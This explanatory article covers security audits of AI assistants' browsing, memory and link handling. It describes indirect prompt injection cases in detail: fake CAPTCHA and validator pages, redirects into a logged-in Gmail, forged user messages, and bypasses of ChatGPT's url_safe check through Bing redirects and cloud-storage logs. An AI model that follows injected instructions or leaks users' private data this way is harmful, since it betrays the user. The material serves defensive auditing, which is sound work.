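# Security Audits of Browsing, Memory and Link Handling in AI Assistants

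## How assistants browse, remember and open links, and what an audit checks

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a software product built around a large language model, a program that continues text. By itself, the model cannot access anything outside the conversation, so companies have added features that let it search the web, remember facts about its user and open links. Features that connect the model to something outside the conversation are called integration points. A security audit tests whether an outsider could use these features against the assistant's user, for instance to steal private data or change what the assistant does.

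### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks when a conference begins and whether the date clashes with anything in their email. The product first assembles one long text, the context, from the system prompt (the company's standing instructions), whatever it has stored about the user, the earlier conversation and the new question. The model's first output may be a tool call, a short structured request for the surrounding software to run a search or open the mailbox. The software does so and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. After some rounds, the model produces an answer in plain text, which the app renders as paragraphs, links and pictures.

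By then, the company's instructions, the user's question, private emails and a stranger's web page are all in the same sequence. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison describes them as "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes). The model cannot reliably distinguish which of them it should take instructions from.

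Prompt injection resembles an older database problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers addressed that problem with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database in a slot that it never executes. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this fix doesn't work for language models, which have no such slot because they only predict the next token from the text so far. Vendors do label outside text as data and train models to rank instructions above it. David C regards these measures as attempts to add a distinction between data and instructions to a technology that has none, and he thinks the weakness may never go away entirely.

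His example of the result is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a screening model to approve the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for this kind of attack. The attacker places instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's assistant, only to an input channel, which is any route by which text or images that the user did not write reach the model. Greshake and colleagues named web pages, emails, pictures and text that a user copies from a hostile site and pastes into the chat. In Microsoft's Edge browser, where a chat sidebar could read the open page, they found that text invisible to the user still affected the model.

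Jailbreaking, in which the user tries to persuade the model to break its own rules, is different from prompt injection. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as a problem that would only embarrass someone else.

### Browsing

In a search, the simplest form of browsing, the product sends a query to a search engine and places titles and short extracts in the model's context, so an attacker can show the model a few sentences at most. A fetch tool adds the full text of a page or PDF. In the documentation for its *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, warns that the tool creates a risk of data theft when the model handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data, and advises developers to use it only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive material.

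*Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes how, as well as fetching pages, OpenAI's agent for Atlas, the company's browser built around ChatGPT, can view them, click and type inside the user's own browser. If the user has logged in to a bank or a mailbox, the agent can act there too. According to OpenAI's help page *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and it paused on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. A logged-out mode withheld the user's existing cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors. Willison quotes OpenAI's security chief recommending that mode for any task that doesn't need an account, and the logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites.

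Limits of this kind apply to a particular product at a particular time. OpenAI has since moved its browser work to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, and in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* it told Atlas users to export their bookmarks before 9 August 2026. The desktop app supports downloads and account logins, so a tester who had confirmed that the Atlas agent could not download a file would have to check again what the newer agent can do.

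### Memory

Memory lets an assistant carry information from one conversation into the next. Products do this in several ways, the simplest of which is a list of saved facts. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes saved memories as details that the user asks ChatGPT to keep or that ChatGPT saves as useful context. Each save is a memory write, in which the product stores a fact or instruction that it will later give to the model.

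Assistants write memory summaries in the background. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a process named "dreaming", which has picked out useful information from a user's chat history since April 2025. OpenAI's newer version continually updates a broad summary. Anthropic's older version rebuilt its summary every 24 hours, while the current one saves short topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An auditor who plants a fact and looks for it in the next conversation may therefore find it at once in Anthropic's current version but have to wait a day in the older one.

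Claude can also search past chats and retrieve passages that match the question. The search appears in the conversation as a tool call, so a tester can observe it. ChatGPT consults the user's history when that seems likely to improve an answer. Depending on the user's plan and region, it may also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail.

Memory is attractive to attackers because it gathers private facts in one place and because it lasts. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an injection copied into memory could persist across sessions, long after the user had closed the page that contained it. An injection can also spread from one product to another if they share a memory. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announces a single memory for ordinary chat and for Claude Cowork, which carries out longer tasks.

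The settings screen gives only a partial view of an assistant's memory. OpenAI warns that its memory summary may omit details, that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor, and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Anthropic lets users read and edit every memory topic, but for business accounts it does not log individual members' edits. Anthropic's Claude leaves health, religion and similar subjects out of memory unless the user opts in, and never stores government ID or financial account numbers. An auditor can test the ban on these numbers by giving the assistant a made-up one and checking whether it appears in a later conversation.

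An assistant can send out remembered data even during normal use. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a user's location or diet, to write a web search query.

### Links and images

An outbound route is any way a request carrying data can leave the product. A link offers several, since the user may click it, the model may fetch it with a tool, or the app may load it automatically, as happens with images.

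An assistant can send data to a website just by loading something from it. As a harmless example, suppose an assistant knows that its user lives in Leeds and loads a weather picture from an address ending in `forecast.png?town=Leeds`. The part after the question mark travels to the weather site with the request, so the site's log now contains the word "Leeds", even though the assistant filled in no form and sent no message. If the address had ended in a line from a private email, the site's owner would have that line. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the same mechanism and adds that the user may notice nothing, since the request can happen in the background. Security researchers use the word "exfiltration" for sending private data to someone who should not have it.

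Images became the standard route for leaking private data because chat apps fetch them automatically. Models write in Markdown, a simple notation in which one line of text can stand for a picture at a given address, and the app fetches that picture when it renders the answer. An injected instruction therefore only has to get the model to write such a line with private data in the address. The app then sends the data without the user clicking anything.

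The usual defence is a link check, a control on whether the app may show, render or fetch an address. Web apps often enforce one through a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load things. In two cases in Willison's collection *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, the browser enforced the list correctly, but the list allowed a site that an attacker could use to collect data. In 2025 Sasi Levi and the firm Noma Security found that the list for Salesforce's Agentforce still included a domain whose registration had lapsed. They registered it, and customer data arrived in their server's log. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on the email assistant Superhuman, whose list allowed images from Google's document site. That site also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store data sent in an ordinary page request, so an attacker could collect the contents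 of other emails in their own form. Both companies fixed the flaw.

Messaging apps add another automatic request, the link preview. Willison (2024) described how a workplace chat app could leak data by fetching a preview of an address that a chatbot had posted, and passed on a remedy from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which is for apps that post to Slack to switch off previews for their own messages. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* has since reported that the agent OpenClaw is exposed to this leak by default when used through Telegram.

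### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. An assistant with all three can leak private data. Memory supplies the private data, browsing supplies the untrusted content, and almost any link can send data out. A browser agent logged in as its user has all three from the start.

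The practical advice is to remove one part of the trifecta, and the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove without making the assistant useless. Willison lists fourteen earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025, across products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others, and says that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, also limits outbound requests, but injected instructions can still affect the answer, as Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. He infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly stop a determined attacker from stealing data. OpenAI's security chief presents the mode as a tool for people at elevated risk who will accept some loss of function.

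The trifecta tests for data theft and misses other harms. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how the security firm used a planted text file and a PDF to get a browsing agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Producing a false answer like this requires neither private data nor a way to send data out, so an audit that looks only for leaks would pass the product.

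### Two questions for an audit

An audit checks how often the model follows injected instructions and whether the surrounding controls still work when it does. The model's resistance comes from its training and the wording of its instructions, and testers report how often it fails as an attack success rate. The enforced controls are ordinary software that applies a rule regardless of what the model outputs.

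OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes both layers in ChatGPT. The company says most attacks it knows of fail because training leads the model to refuse. For the rest, a control called Safe Url is designed to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and then block the request or ask the user to confirm it. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of OpenAI's tests, so a single failed attempt is very weak evidence of resistance.

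Resistance can also depend on how the confidentiality policy is worded. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that a model leaked a secret in 31.9 percent of trials, but in none once its policy forbade disclosure "in any form". With a policy that named specific behaviours without that catch-all, the rate was 48.8 percent. In the same paper, a dedicated injection detector flagged every variant with no false alarms, whereas OpenAI says that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, which read like a plausible request from a colleague. Both can be true, because a detector that does well on one set of variants may still fail against an attacker who keeps rewriting the attack.

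David C prefers controls that do not depend on a model. He advises designers to assume that an injection can trigger the worst action the model's tools allow, and to limit those tools accordingly. Such controls seem the sounder basis for a guarantee, though the guarantee is narrow. OpenAI, for example, says its link check aims to stop data from leaking unnoticed through a link's address, and does not make the page's content trustworthy.

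A test of the finished product measures the model and the product's controls together. In *The Framing Gap*, the ChatGPT product did not leak in any of 48 valid trials, while the model that developers access directly leaked in up to 100 percent. The paper does not attribute the difference to any mechanism, because it had no view inside the product. To test the controls alone, a tester has to assume that the model fails. For example, the tester can openly ask the assistant to request an address that contains a canary, a unique and harmless string, and then look for that string in the log of a server the tester owns. Some products approve any address that the user typed, so a tester who pastes the full address into the chat tests only that exception and does not learn how the product handles other addresses.

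### Who does the testing

In a commissioned audit, the vendor invites an outside team, agrees on the scope with it and can give it access that other outsiders lack. The results apply only within that scope. Anthropic, for instance, commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack its coding assistant with 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts against three Claude models succeeded in a mode where software, rather than the user, screens the agent's actions. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that the mode could stop a malicious software package posing as a routine setup step.

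Uninvited researchers choose their own targets and publish what they find, but they work from outside the company. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger describes reporting image-based exfiltration to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft blocked the images in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI had no reward programme for such reports and, he says, little interest in fixing the problem. When it added a link check in December, he had to work out its rules by experiment.

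A vendor's own testers can see the code and the logs, and the vendor decides what to publish. OpenAI states that most attacks fail because the assistant refuses, but it gives no count of attacks. Its paper on the link check gave outsiders much more information, and Rehberger praised it for that. He also questioned whether every developer in the company knows that the control exists and has applied it in each app, which no description of the control can show.

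## Perplexity Comet: a threat model and audit before launch

Comet is a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. An assistant in its sidebar can read the open page, search the user's browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Before the launch, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack these features. The firm's write-up, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, came out in February 2026 and covers tests from April 2025. It describes five exploits. In each, the user asked for a summary of a page that the testers controlled, and the assistant copied emails from the user's Gmail account and sent them to the testers' server.

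### How TRAIL builds a threat model

The testers worked from a threat model, a written account of what needs protection, who might attack it, through which channels, and which controls protect it. They used a method called TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle). According to Trail of Bits (2025), TRAIL grew out of Mozilla's Rapid Risk Assessment, which examines a single component, and extends it to whole systems and every connection inside them.

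The modellers first list the components, with help from the people who built them, and write down any unrecorded assumptions. They then draw a trust boundary wherever a security control separates, or should separate, two components. Data that crosses the boundary needs checking because the two sides are not equally trusted. Components that share boundaries form a trust zone. According to Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), a new component belongs in an existing zone if an intruder who reached another component there would automatically reach the new one too.

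Next, the modellers pair each connection with the people who could misuse it. Listing these pairs, called threat actor paths, makes it harder to miss a route that nobody happened to think of. A threat scenario then describes how someone could exploit one connection across a boundary. For example, a 2023 threat model covered Pacman, which installs software on Arch Linux. Pacman always takes the highest version of a package it can find, so an attacker could add a higher-numbered package with the same name to one of the remote sources. This attack doesn't require a coding error, so a search for bugs could easily miss it.

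A lightweight threat model ends with such scenarios and some general advice. A comprehensive one also includes how severe each problem is, how hard it would be to exploit, and both a quick fix and a lasting one. Trail of Bits also uses its threat models to decide what to attack in later tests, as it did with Comet.

A threat model describes the system as it stood on the day of the assessment. Trail of Bits tells clients to revise theirs whenever a change adds a component, a trust zone, a kind of attacker or a connection between zones. For each new connection, they should ask whether it lets anyone new send data out of the system.

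### Two trust zones and three tools

Trail of Bits divided Comet into two main trust zones: the user's machine, which holds the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions. The session on the server chooses the next action after reading text that may come from a stranger, while the cookies that give access to the user's mailbox are on the user's machine. Three of the assistant's tools carry data between the two zones.

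The first tool takes a web address from the session and returns the text of the page. The address can carry private text out, and the returned text can also be private. In the tests, the assistant obtained Gmail content. Gmail shows only a sign-in page to visitors without a valid login, so at least some of the assistant's requests must have used the user's login.

The browser-control tool gives the session the broadest access. The session sends commands to the user's machine and receives whatever the browser shows, including pages from any site where the user is logged in. It can also write to those sites by filling in forms.

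A history search sends the server a record of the pages the user has visited. That record may reveal an illness or a job search. It probably also contains page titles, so an attacker could have put text in it through the title of a page the user once visited. Trail of Bits published no exploit that used the history tool, and the tool's row in the table below is an inference from what such a search returns.

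| Feature | Input channel | Data within reach | Outbound route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the open page | Page text, including comments by strangers and text the user cannot see | Whatever the page shows | None of its own |
| Fetching a URL | Text of the fetched page, or of the page it redirects to | Pages that open with the user's login, such as Gmail | The requested address, which can contain data |
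| Controlling the browser | Every page the assistant opens | Every account where the user is logged in | Forms, posts, messages and visited addresses |
| Searching history | Titles and addresses of pages visited earlier | The user's browsing record | None of its own |

A feature with no outbound route still needs protection, because data that the assistant obtained with one tool can leave through another.

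### Four techniques, five exploits

Trail of Bits groups its injections into four techniques. The testers disguised some as instructions for summarising the page and others as a security mechanism, such as a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors). They also formatted text to look like system instructions from the developer or a message from the user. Most of the exploits combined two of these techniques.

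Two exploits used fake security checks. In the first, the testers built a page with a fake abuse check that required the assistant to copy the text of a second page for verification. They added privacy assurances and threatened a 24-hour lockout. In the second, they invented a policy that required the assistant to have pages validated before summarising them. The fake validator collected the emails while reporting, with 98 percent confidence, that the content was safe.

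In another exploit, the testers presented an article as three fragments on separate pages. The assistant was supposed to fetch and combine them by visiting another address. One fragment led to the user's Gmail. A variant added a fake system warning that the assistant might be shut down for poor performance.

In the fifth exploit, the testers impersonated the user. A forged message on the first page said the user had picked the wrong page, and it authorised the assistant to share personal information with the testers' site. The second page then relied on that permission. Trail of Bits compares this to privilege escalation, in which an intruder uses limited access to gain more.

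The account says that the assistant would "often" follow such text but gives no attack success rates. This is enough to show that the attacks were practical, but not to estimate how likely one was to work.

### Redirects into a logged-in site

Four of the five exploits reached Gmail through a redirect, a web server response that sends the browser to a different address. Browsers follow redirects automatically, and sites use them for ordinary purposes such as moving a page.

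The assistant first requested an address that looked like part of the article or the security check but was on the testers' own site. The testers' server redirected the request to Gmail. The browser followed the redirect and attached the cookies it held for Gmail, as it does for any site, so Gmail recognised the user and returned their mail. The assistant treated the mail as the text it had requested and passed it on as instructed.

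The first address was a public page on the same site the user was reading, so a control that checked only that address would have allowed the request, even under a rule against leaving the site. The redirect also made the injection harder for the model to recognise, because the injected text did not have to mention Gmail.

A working control has to check every address in the redirect chain and return no text if the last one breaks the rule. Alternatively, the tool can fetch pages without the user's cookies, in which case Gmail returns only its sign-in page. An auditor can test either control by asking the assistant to fetch a page that redirects to a test account containing a canary, then checking whether the canary appears in the chat. This misuse of redirects is the reverse of an open redirect, in which an address on a trusted site forwards the visitor to a destination the attacker chose.

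In ordinary browsing, a redirect to Gmail is harmless. The site that sent the user there can't read their inbox, because the browser's same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading the contents of another. Comet's assistant could read both sites and carry text between them, so the policy no longer protected the inbox.

Stricter redirect handling would not have been enough by itself. The exploit that impersonated the user sent the assistant to Gmail directly.

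### A result that depended on typing errors

The testers accidentally misspelled three words in the fragments exploit's fake system warning. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it. Trail of Bits was somewhat surprised to conclude that the exploit worked only with the errors.

The firm doesn't explain the effect or say how often it ran each version. A language model can respond differently to the same text on different runs, so if the firm made only a few attempts, the apparent effect of spelling could be chance. But a tester who had tried only the corrected version would have wrongly concluded that Comet resisted the attack. Retests have the same problem. If the tester repeats only the original wording after a vendor fixes a flaw, a pass may mean only that the product now rejects that wording.

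One remedy is to generate many variants automatically. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) presents a tool that does this in a live browser, with a language model writing the variants. (Fuzzing is the practice of feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs.)

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Perplexity and two universities, has since measured how much revising an injection helps an attacker. The researchers tested injections, mostly taken from live websites, on seven models acting as browser agents. With their original wording, the injections succeeded on between 0.49 and 4.00 percent of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. When a program revised each failed injection in response to the agent's actions, for up to 64 attempts in all, success rose to between 30.66 and 95.41 percent.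 The agents ran in a sandbox without Comet's defences, so these are not success rates for Comet, but they show that testing a single fixed wording of an injection establishes little about an agent's security.

### Which recommendations software can enforce

Trail of Bits makes five recommendations for companies that build AI into their products. Ordinary software can enforce some of them, while others depend on the model's judgement or on people.

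The easiest defense to enforce is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. If Comet had given the model only the text of the open page and no tools when handling summary requests, all five exploits would have failed, even if the model had treated the whole injection as genuine. This restriction would have little effect on summaries. However, a user who wants help with their email has to give the agent access to the mailbox. The product would therefore need to set permissions for each task before the model reads any outside text.

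The firm also advises developers to treat system prompts, user input and external content as separate trust levels. Software can record where each piece of text came from, but, as David C warned, the model may still confuse instructions with data. The record is useful for decisions that the software makes itself. In the impersonation exploit, a web page appeared to grant permission to share personal data. This would have had no effect if the product had stored permissions outside the model's context and changed them only when the user clicked a button.

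A third recommendation is to validate, sanitise and monitor whatever enters the AI system, as developers do with other untrusted input. Such a filter can run outside the main model, but it will sometimes misclassify sentences as hostile or harmless. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection usually makes attacks less likely to succeed without eliminating any class of attack. It also argues that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for agents with access to email or banking.

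The remaining two recommendations, to start threat modelling from day one and to test regularly with a library of injection techniques, are tasks for people. They help a company decide where to put controls and check whether those controls work, but they do not block attacks themselves.

None of the five deals directly with where data may be sent. In every exploit, the assistant took text from Gmail and submitted it to an unrelated site. A rule that blocked such transfers, or required the user's approval first, would have stopped every exploit at the last step, regardless of how the testers worded the injection.

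### Brave's uninvited finding

In July 2025, three months after the audit, the browser company Brave examined Comet while developing a similar agent for its own assistant, Leo. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib describe placing instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a spoiler tag that hides text until the reader clicks on it. When a user asked Comet to summarise the thread, the assistant looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and requested a one-time login code. It then read the code in Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. An attacker could use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

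As in the audit, a request for a summary triggered the attack, and the private data was in Gmail. But the attacker didn't need a website, since anyone can comment on Reddit. The data left through a public reply on a well-known site instead of going to a suspicious server, so a link check that blocked unfamiliar domains would not have stopped it.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity had a first fix in place on 27 July, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, and Brave published the details a week later. Brave then updated its post to say that further tests showed Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again. The post does not mention a final fix.

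Chaikin and Kaul Sahib propose four changes, two of which software can enforce without trusting the model. The browser can require the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email, and it can keep agentic browsing in a separate mode that users can't enter by accident. A confirmation step before the Reddit reply would have given the user a chance to notice the login code in it. They also propose separating the user's instructions from page content and independently checking each planned action against what the user asked for. That check probably requires another model, which could also make mistakes. Brave competes with Perplexity, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its account is specific enough for others to test.

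### Perplexity's published defences

Perplexity's main technical response is *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), a research paper from November. Its threat model includes the user, the agent and the outside web, and only the agent is trusted. *BrowseSafe* assumes that an attacker may own a whole website or may only be able to post on someone else's, which covers both the audit's exploits and Brave's.

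The defence first labels each tool that could return untrusted content, including web pages, emails, calendar events and uploaded files. Whenever the agent uses one of these tools, a separate classifier scans the raw result rather than a model-written summary, which an injection could also have influenced. The system divides long pages into chunks and rejects the whole page if the classifier flags any chunk. It then replaces the result with a short notice to the agent explaining what happened, without repeating the hostile text. The scan runs while the agent plans its next step, so an auditor should check that no tool call can go out before the classifier returns its verdict.

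On a test set of 3,680 pages, the classifier caught 84.1 percent of the attacks, and 97.8 percent of the pages it flagged contained an attack. It took less than a second, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the best general-purpose models in the comparison, took between 23 and 36 seconds. Zhang and colleagues set the classifier to aim for false alarms on 1 percent of harmless pages, and note that it would catch considerably more attacks with a limit of 5 or 10 percent. Even at 1 percent, an agent that reads a hundred harmless pages during a long task has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

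The classifier did worse when the researchers tested it on attacks in places they had left out of its training data, such as a table cell or a footer. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, fell from about 0.90 in the standard test to 0.788. They did not test instructions inside images. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that the security firm Lasso got 36 percent of its attacks past the classifier within hours, using standard techniques. That figure covers only the classifier, and an attack that gets past it succeeds only if the agent follows the injected instructions.

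The design also looks for hostile text but does not track private text. The emails in the audit contained nothing hostile for a classifier to flag on their way out. If the classifier missed the injection on the first page, nothing the paper tested would have kept the emails from leaving. Zhang and colleagues mention that a larger system could also scan what the agent sends to its tools, but they leave testing that to future work.

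Perplexity has since rebuilt its test set. Chen and colleagues added separate categories for fake policy updates and fake verification requests because they often found them on live websites. Trail of Bits had used both techniques against Comet in April 2025. Their paper's results also support the decision to keep detection separate from the agent. In 74.15 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the same page as an attack in a separate classification test.

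ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* reports that Perplexity also added a visible record of the assistant's actions and required the assistant to ask permission before steps such as logging in or completing a purchase. The login and purchase prompts would not have stopped the audit's exploits, because the user was already logged in to Gmail and the exploits involved no purchases.

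### What the audit prevented

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits published no retest, so outsiders cannot confirm that the five exploits stopped working. Even if they did, a user could still lose data from Gmail in July by asking Comet for a summary, as Brave showed.

The most likely explanation is that Perplexity blocked the particular exploits but did not fix the weaknesses that made them possible. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib found that Comet passed part of the page to the model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions, and that the assistant had the user's full access to logged-in sites while it wrote a summary. Trail of Bits' exploits had relied on the same weaknesses. It is also possible that the July version differed from the one Trail of Bits tested, and that a later change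 reintroduced a weakness. Reports of vulnerabilities continued into the autumn. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes how hidden prompts made Comet display phishing links, a flaw that Perplexity rated as more serious after reassessing it.

The audit went unpublished for ten months, so nobody outside the two companies could use it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 AI agents up to 31 December 2025. They found no third-party testing of Comet, although Trail of Bits had tested it in April 2025. They found documented third-party tests for only three agents, but some of the others may also have had private audits. A customer choosing a browser in 2025 could not have distinguished a product with an unpublished audit from an untested one.

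## ChatGPT's link check, tested from 2023 to 2025

Perplexity's main published defence for Comet scans the text coming into the assistant. OpenAI also controls the requests going out of ChatGPT. In December 2023, eight months after Johann Rehberger reported the image leak, the company added a link check named `url_safe`. OpenAI didn't publish the check's rules, and outside researchers spent the next two years working them out.

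### Where the check sits

Before ChatGPT's web app loads an image, it sends the image's address to OpenAI's server, which returns whether the address is safe. If it isn't, the app never requests the image, and the outside site receives nothing. *HackedGPT*, published by the security firm Tenable in November 2025, adds that the check also covers most links, and that ChatGPT leaves unsafe links out of its answer.

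Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how Rehberger tested the check on the morning he noticed it. During a live demonstration the day before, his server had received a consenting volunteer's conversation. Now OpenAI's server marked a URL on his domain that included an email address as unsafe.

Microsoft had fixed the same leak in Bing Chat with a content security policy, according to Embrace The Red. Anyone can read such a policy in the browser. OpenAI kept its rules on its own server, so testers could see the result of each check but not the reason for it. Willison (2023) called OpenAI's approach a "half-baked solution" in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* and expected that a creative attacker could still hide data in subdomains or filenames.

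The design helped testers by letting them send addresses straight to the check and read the verdicts without first getting the model to write a link. By 2025 the app no longer exposed these calls, so testers had to rely on canaries and their own server logs instead.

### Working out the rule from outside

In the address `https://pictures.example.com/cats/one.png?size=2`, the domain is `example.com`, the subdomain is `pictures`, the path is `/cats/one.png`, and the parameters follow the question mark. Anyone who owns a domain can invent subdomains, paths and parameters for free, so any of them can carry data. To find out which parts a link check examines, a tester changes one part, keeps the rest the same and compares the verdicts.

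Rehberger first tested 36 images on his own domain that differed only in filename, one for each letter and digit. Embrace The Red reports that nine passed. The check accepted `a.png`, for example, but rejected `d.png`. A rule based only on the domain would have accepted or rejected all 36, so the check must have depended on something else. Rehberger couldn't tell what, but he wondered whether ChatGPT was looking up addresses in Bing's index. The nine accepted characters were enough for him to leak the word "hi", one image per letter. He advised OpenAI to limit the number of images in an answer.

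Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, which dates from shortly after ChatGPT gained its memory feature, shows more clearly how the check behaved. A researcher at the security firm sent the check different kinds of address and got these verdicts.

| Address sent to the check | Verdict | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any string from the user's own text, even if it is not a valid address | Safe | The check searches that text for a match |
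| A bare domain the user never mentioned | Safe | Each new domain costs money, which makes it an expensive way to carry data |
| A subdomain of an ordinary domain, which the user never mentioned | Unsafe | Subdomains are free and can carry data |
| Any subdomain of google.com | Safe | Some large sites have an exception |
| Any subdomain, path or parameters on openai.com | Safe | OpenAI's own site has a wider exception |

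The check counted custom instructions, the preferences that ChatGPT applies to every conversation, as the user's own text, so an attacker who changed them could get addresses approved in advance. If the user's text contained a long address, the check also accepted that address cut off at any point, and an injection could use the different lengths to stand for different characters. A tester can look for this weakness by sending the full address, a shortened copy and a copy with one character changed. Only the full address will pass if the check requires an exact match.

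*Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) demonstrated an attack that an exact match would not have stopped. At the time, ChatGPT opened an address only if the user's message contained it in full. Schwartzman hid an instruction in a long piece of code that a victim might paste into the chat. The code listed several addresses, one for each age range, and told ChatGPT to open the one that fitted the user. ChatGPT could open any of them because they were all in the user's message. The site's owner learned the user's age range from which page ChatGPT requested.

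A choice among *n* addresses can carry up to log₂ *n* bits. Eight addresses, one for each age range, can carry 3 bits. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, a single request can reveal one character, or about 5.2 bits. A check that judges each address separately can slow this leak but can't stop it. Schwartzman suggested asking the user before opening any link, or refusing to open links when the message contains pasted text. He reported the problem to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies, and the outcome was "not applicable".

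Imperva concluded that the slower rate would still make it much harder for attackers to extract large amounts of data consistently without detection.

By November 2025, Tenable had inferred that the factors in the check included how trustworthy the domain was, whether the subdomain and parameters existed and were trusted, and what the conversation already contained. OpenAI may have changed the rules since Imperva's tests. Anyone repeating the experiments should start a new conversation for each address and clear the custom instructions first, because text left over from one trial could make the next address pass.

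### Trusted sites that forward visitors or share their logs

Tenable noticed that addresses on bing.com always passed the check. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gives each search result a tracking link, a fixed bing.com address that forwards the visitor to the site. Every page in Bing's index therefore has a bing.com address that leads to it, including any page an attacker gets indexed. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* describes this as "essentially an open redirect as a service".

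The check approved the bing.com address. When the app requested the image, Bing forwarded the request to Tenable's server. A domain's reputation indicates only who runs the first server a request reaches, and if that server forwards requests, someone else can choose where they end up. Imperva had raised the same concern about google.com and openai.com, although it didn't report finding an open redirect on either.

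Adding data to a Bing tracking link breaks it, so Tenable got one page indexed for each letter of the alphabet, which gave each letter its own link. ChatGPT leaked the word "Hello" by loading the links for its five letters in order. An auditor can test for this weakness by setting up a forwarding link on a trusted site that leads to their own page, then checking whether a request reaches their server. A repaired check has to examine the final destination before contacting it, because the request alone reveals the letter to the attacker.

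By January 2026, OpenAI had adopted a provenance rule, a link check that requires the exact address to come from an approved source. That month, it cited redirects as one reason why a list of trusted sites isn't enough.

A trusted site can also leak data without forwarding anyone. In Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, Rehberger sets out three conditions for this: the site has to pass the check, accept data in an ordinary page request, and let the attacker see what arrived. GitHub passed the check, so he could store instructions there for ChatGPT to read. But he couldn't use it to collect data, because only its owner, Microsoft, could read its logs.

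Microsoft's windows.net met all three conditions. Customers of Microsoft's cloud storage receive an address on that domain and can inspect their own request logs. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger shows how a hostile PDF could make ChatGPT send the user's recent chat history to a storage account he controlled. Each address could contain whole passages, rather than the single letter a Bing link could carry. He found that he could also read server logs on apache.org.

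Rehberger reported these domains to OpenAI in October 2024 and was surprised that some still worked when he returned to them in 2025. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, which stopped the attacks he had presented. He also recommended that OpenAI publish its list of trusted domains and let business customers change it. An auditor could then check, for each listed site, whether an outsider can create an address there and see visits to it.

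### Tenable's seven findings as one test

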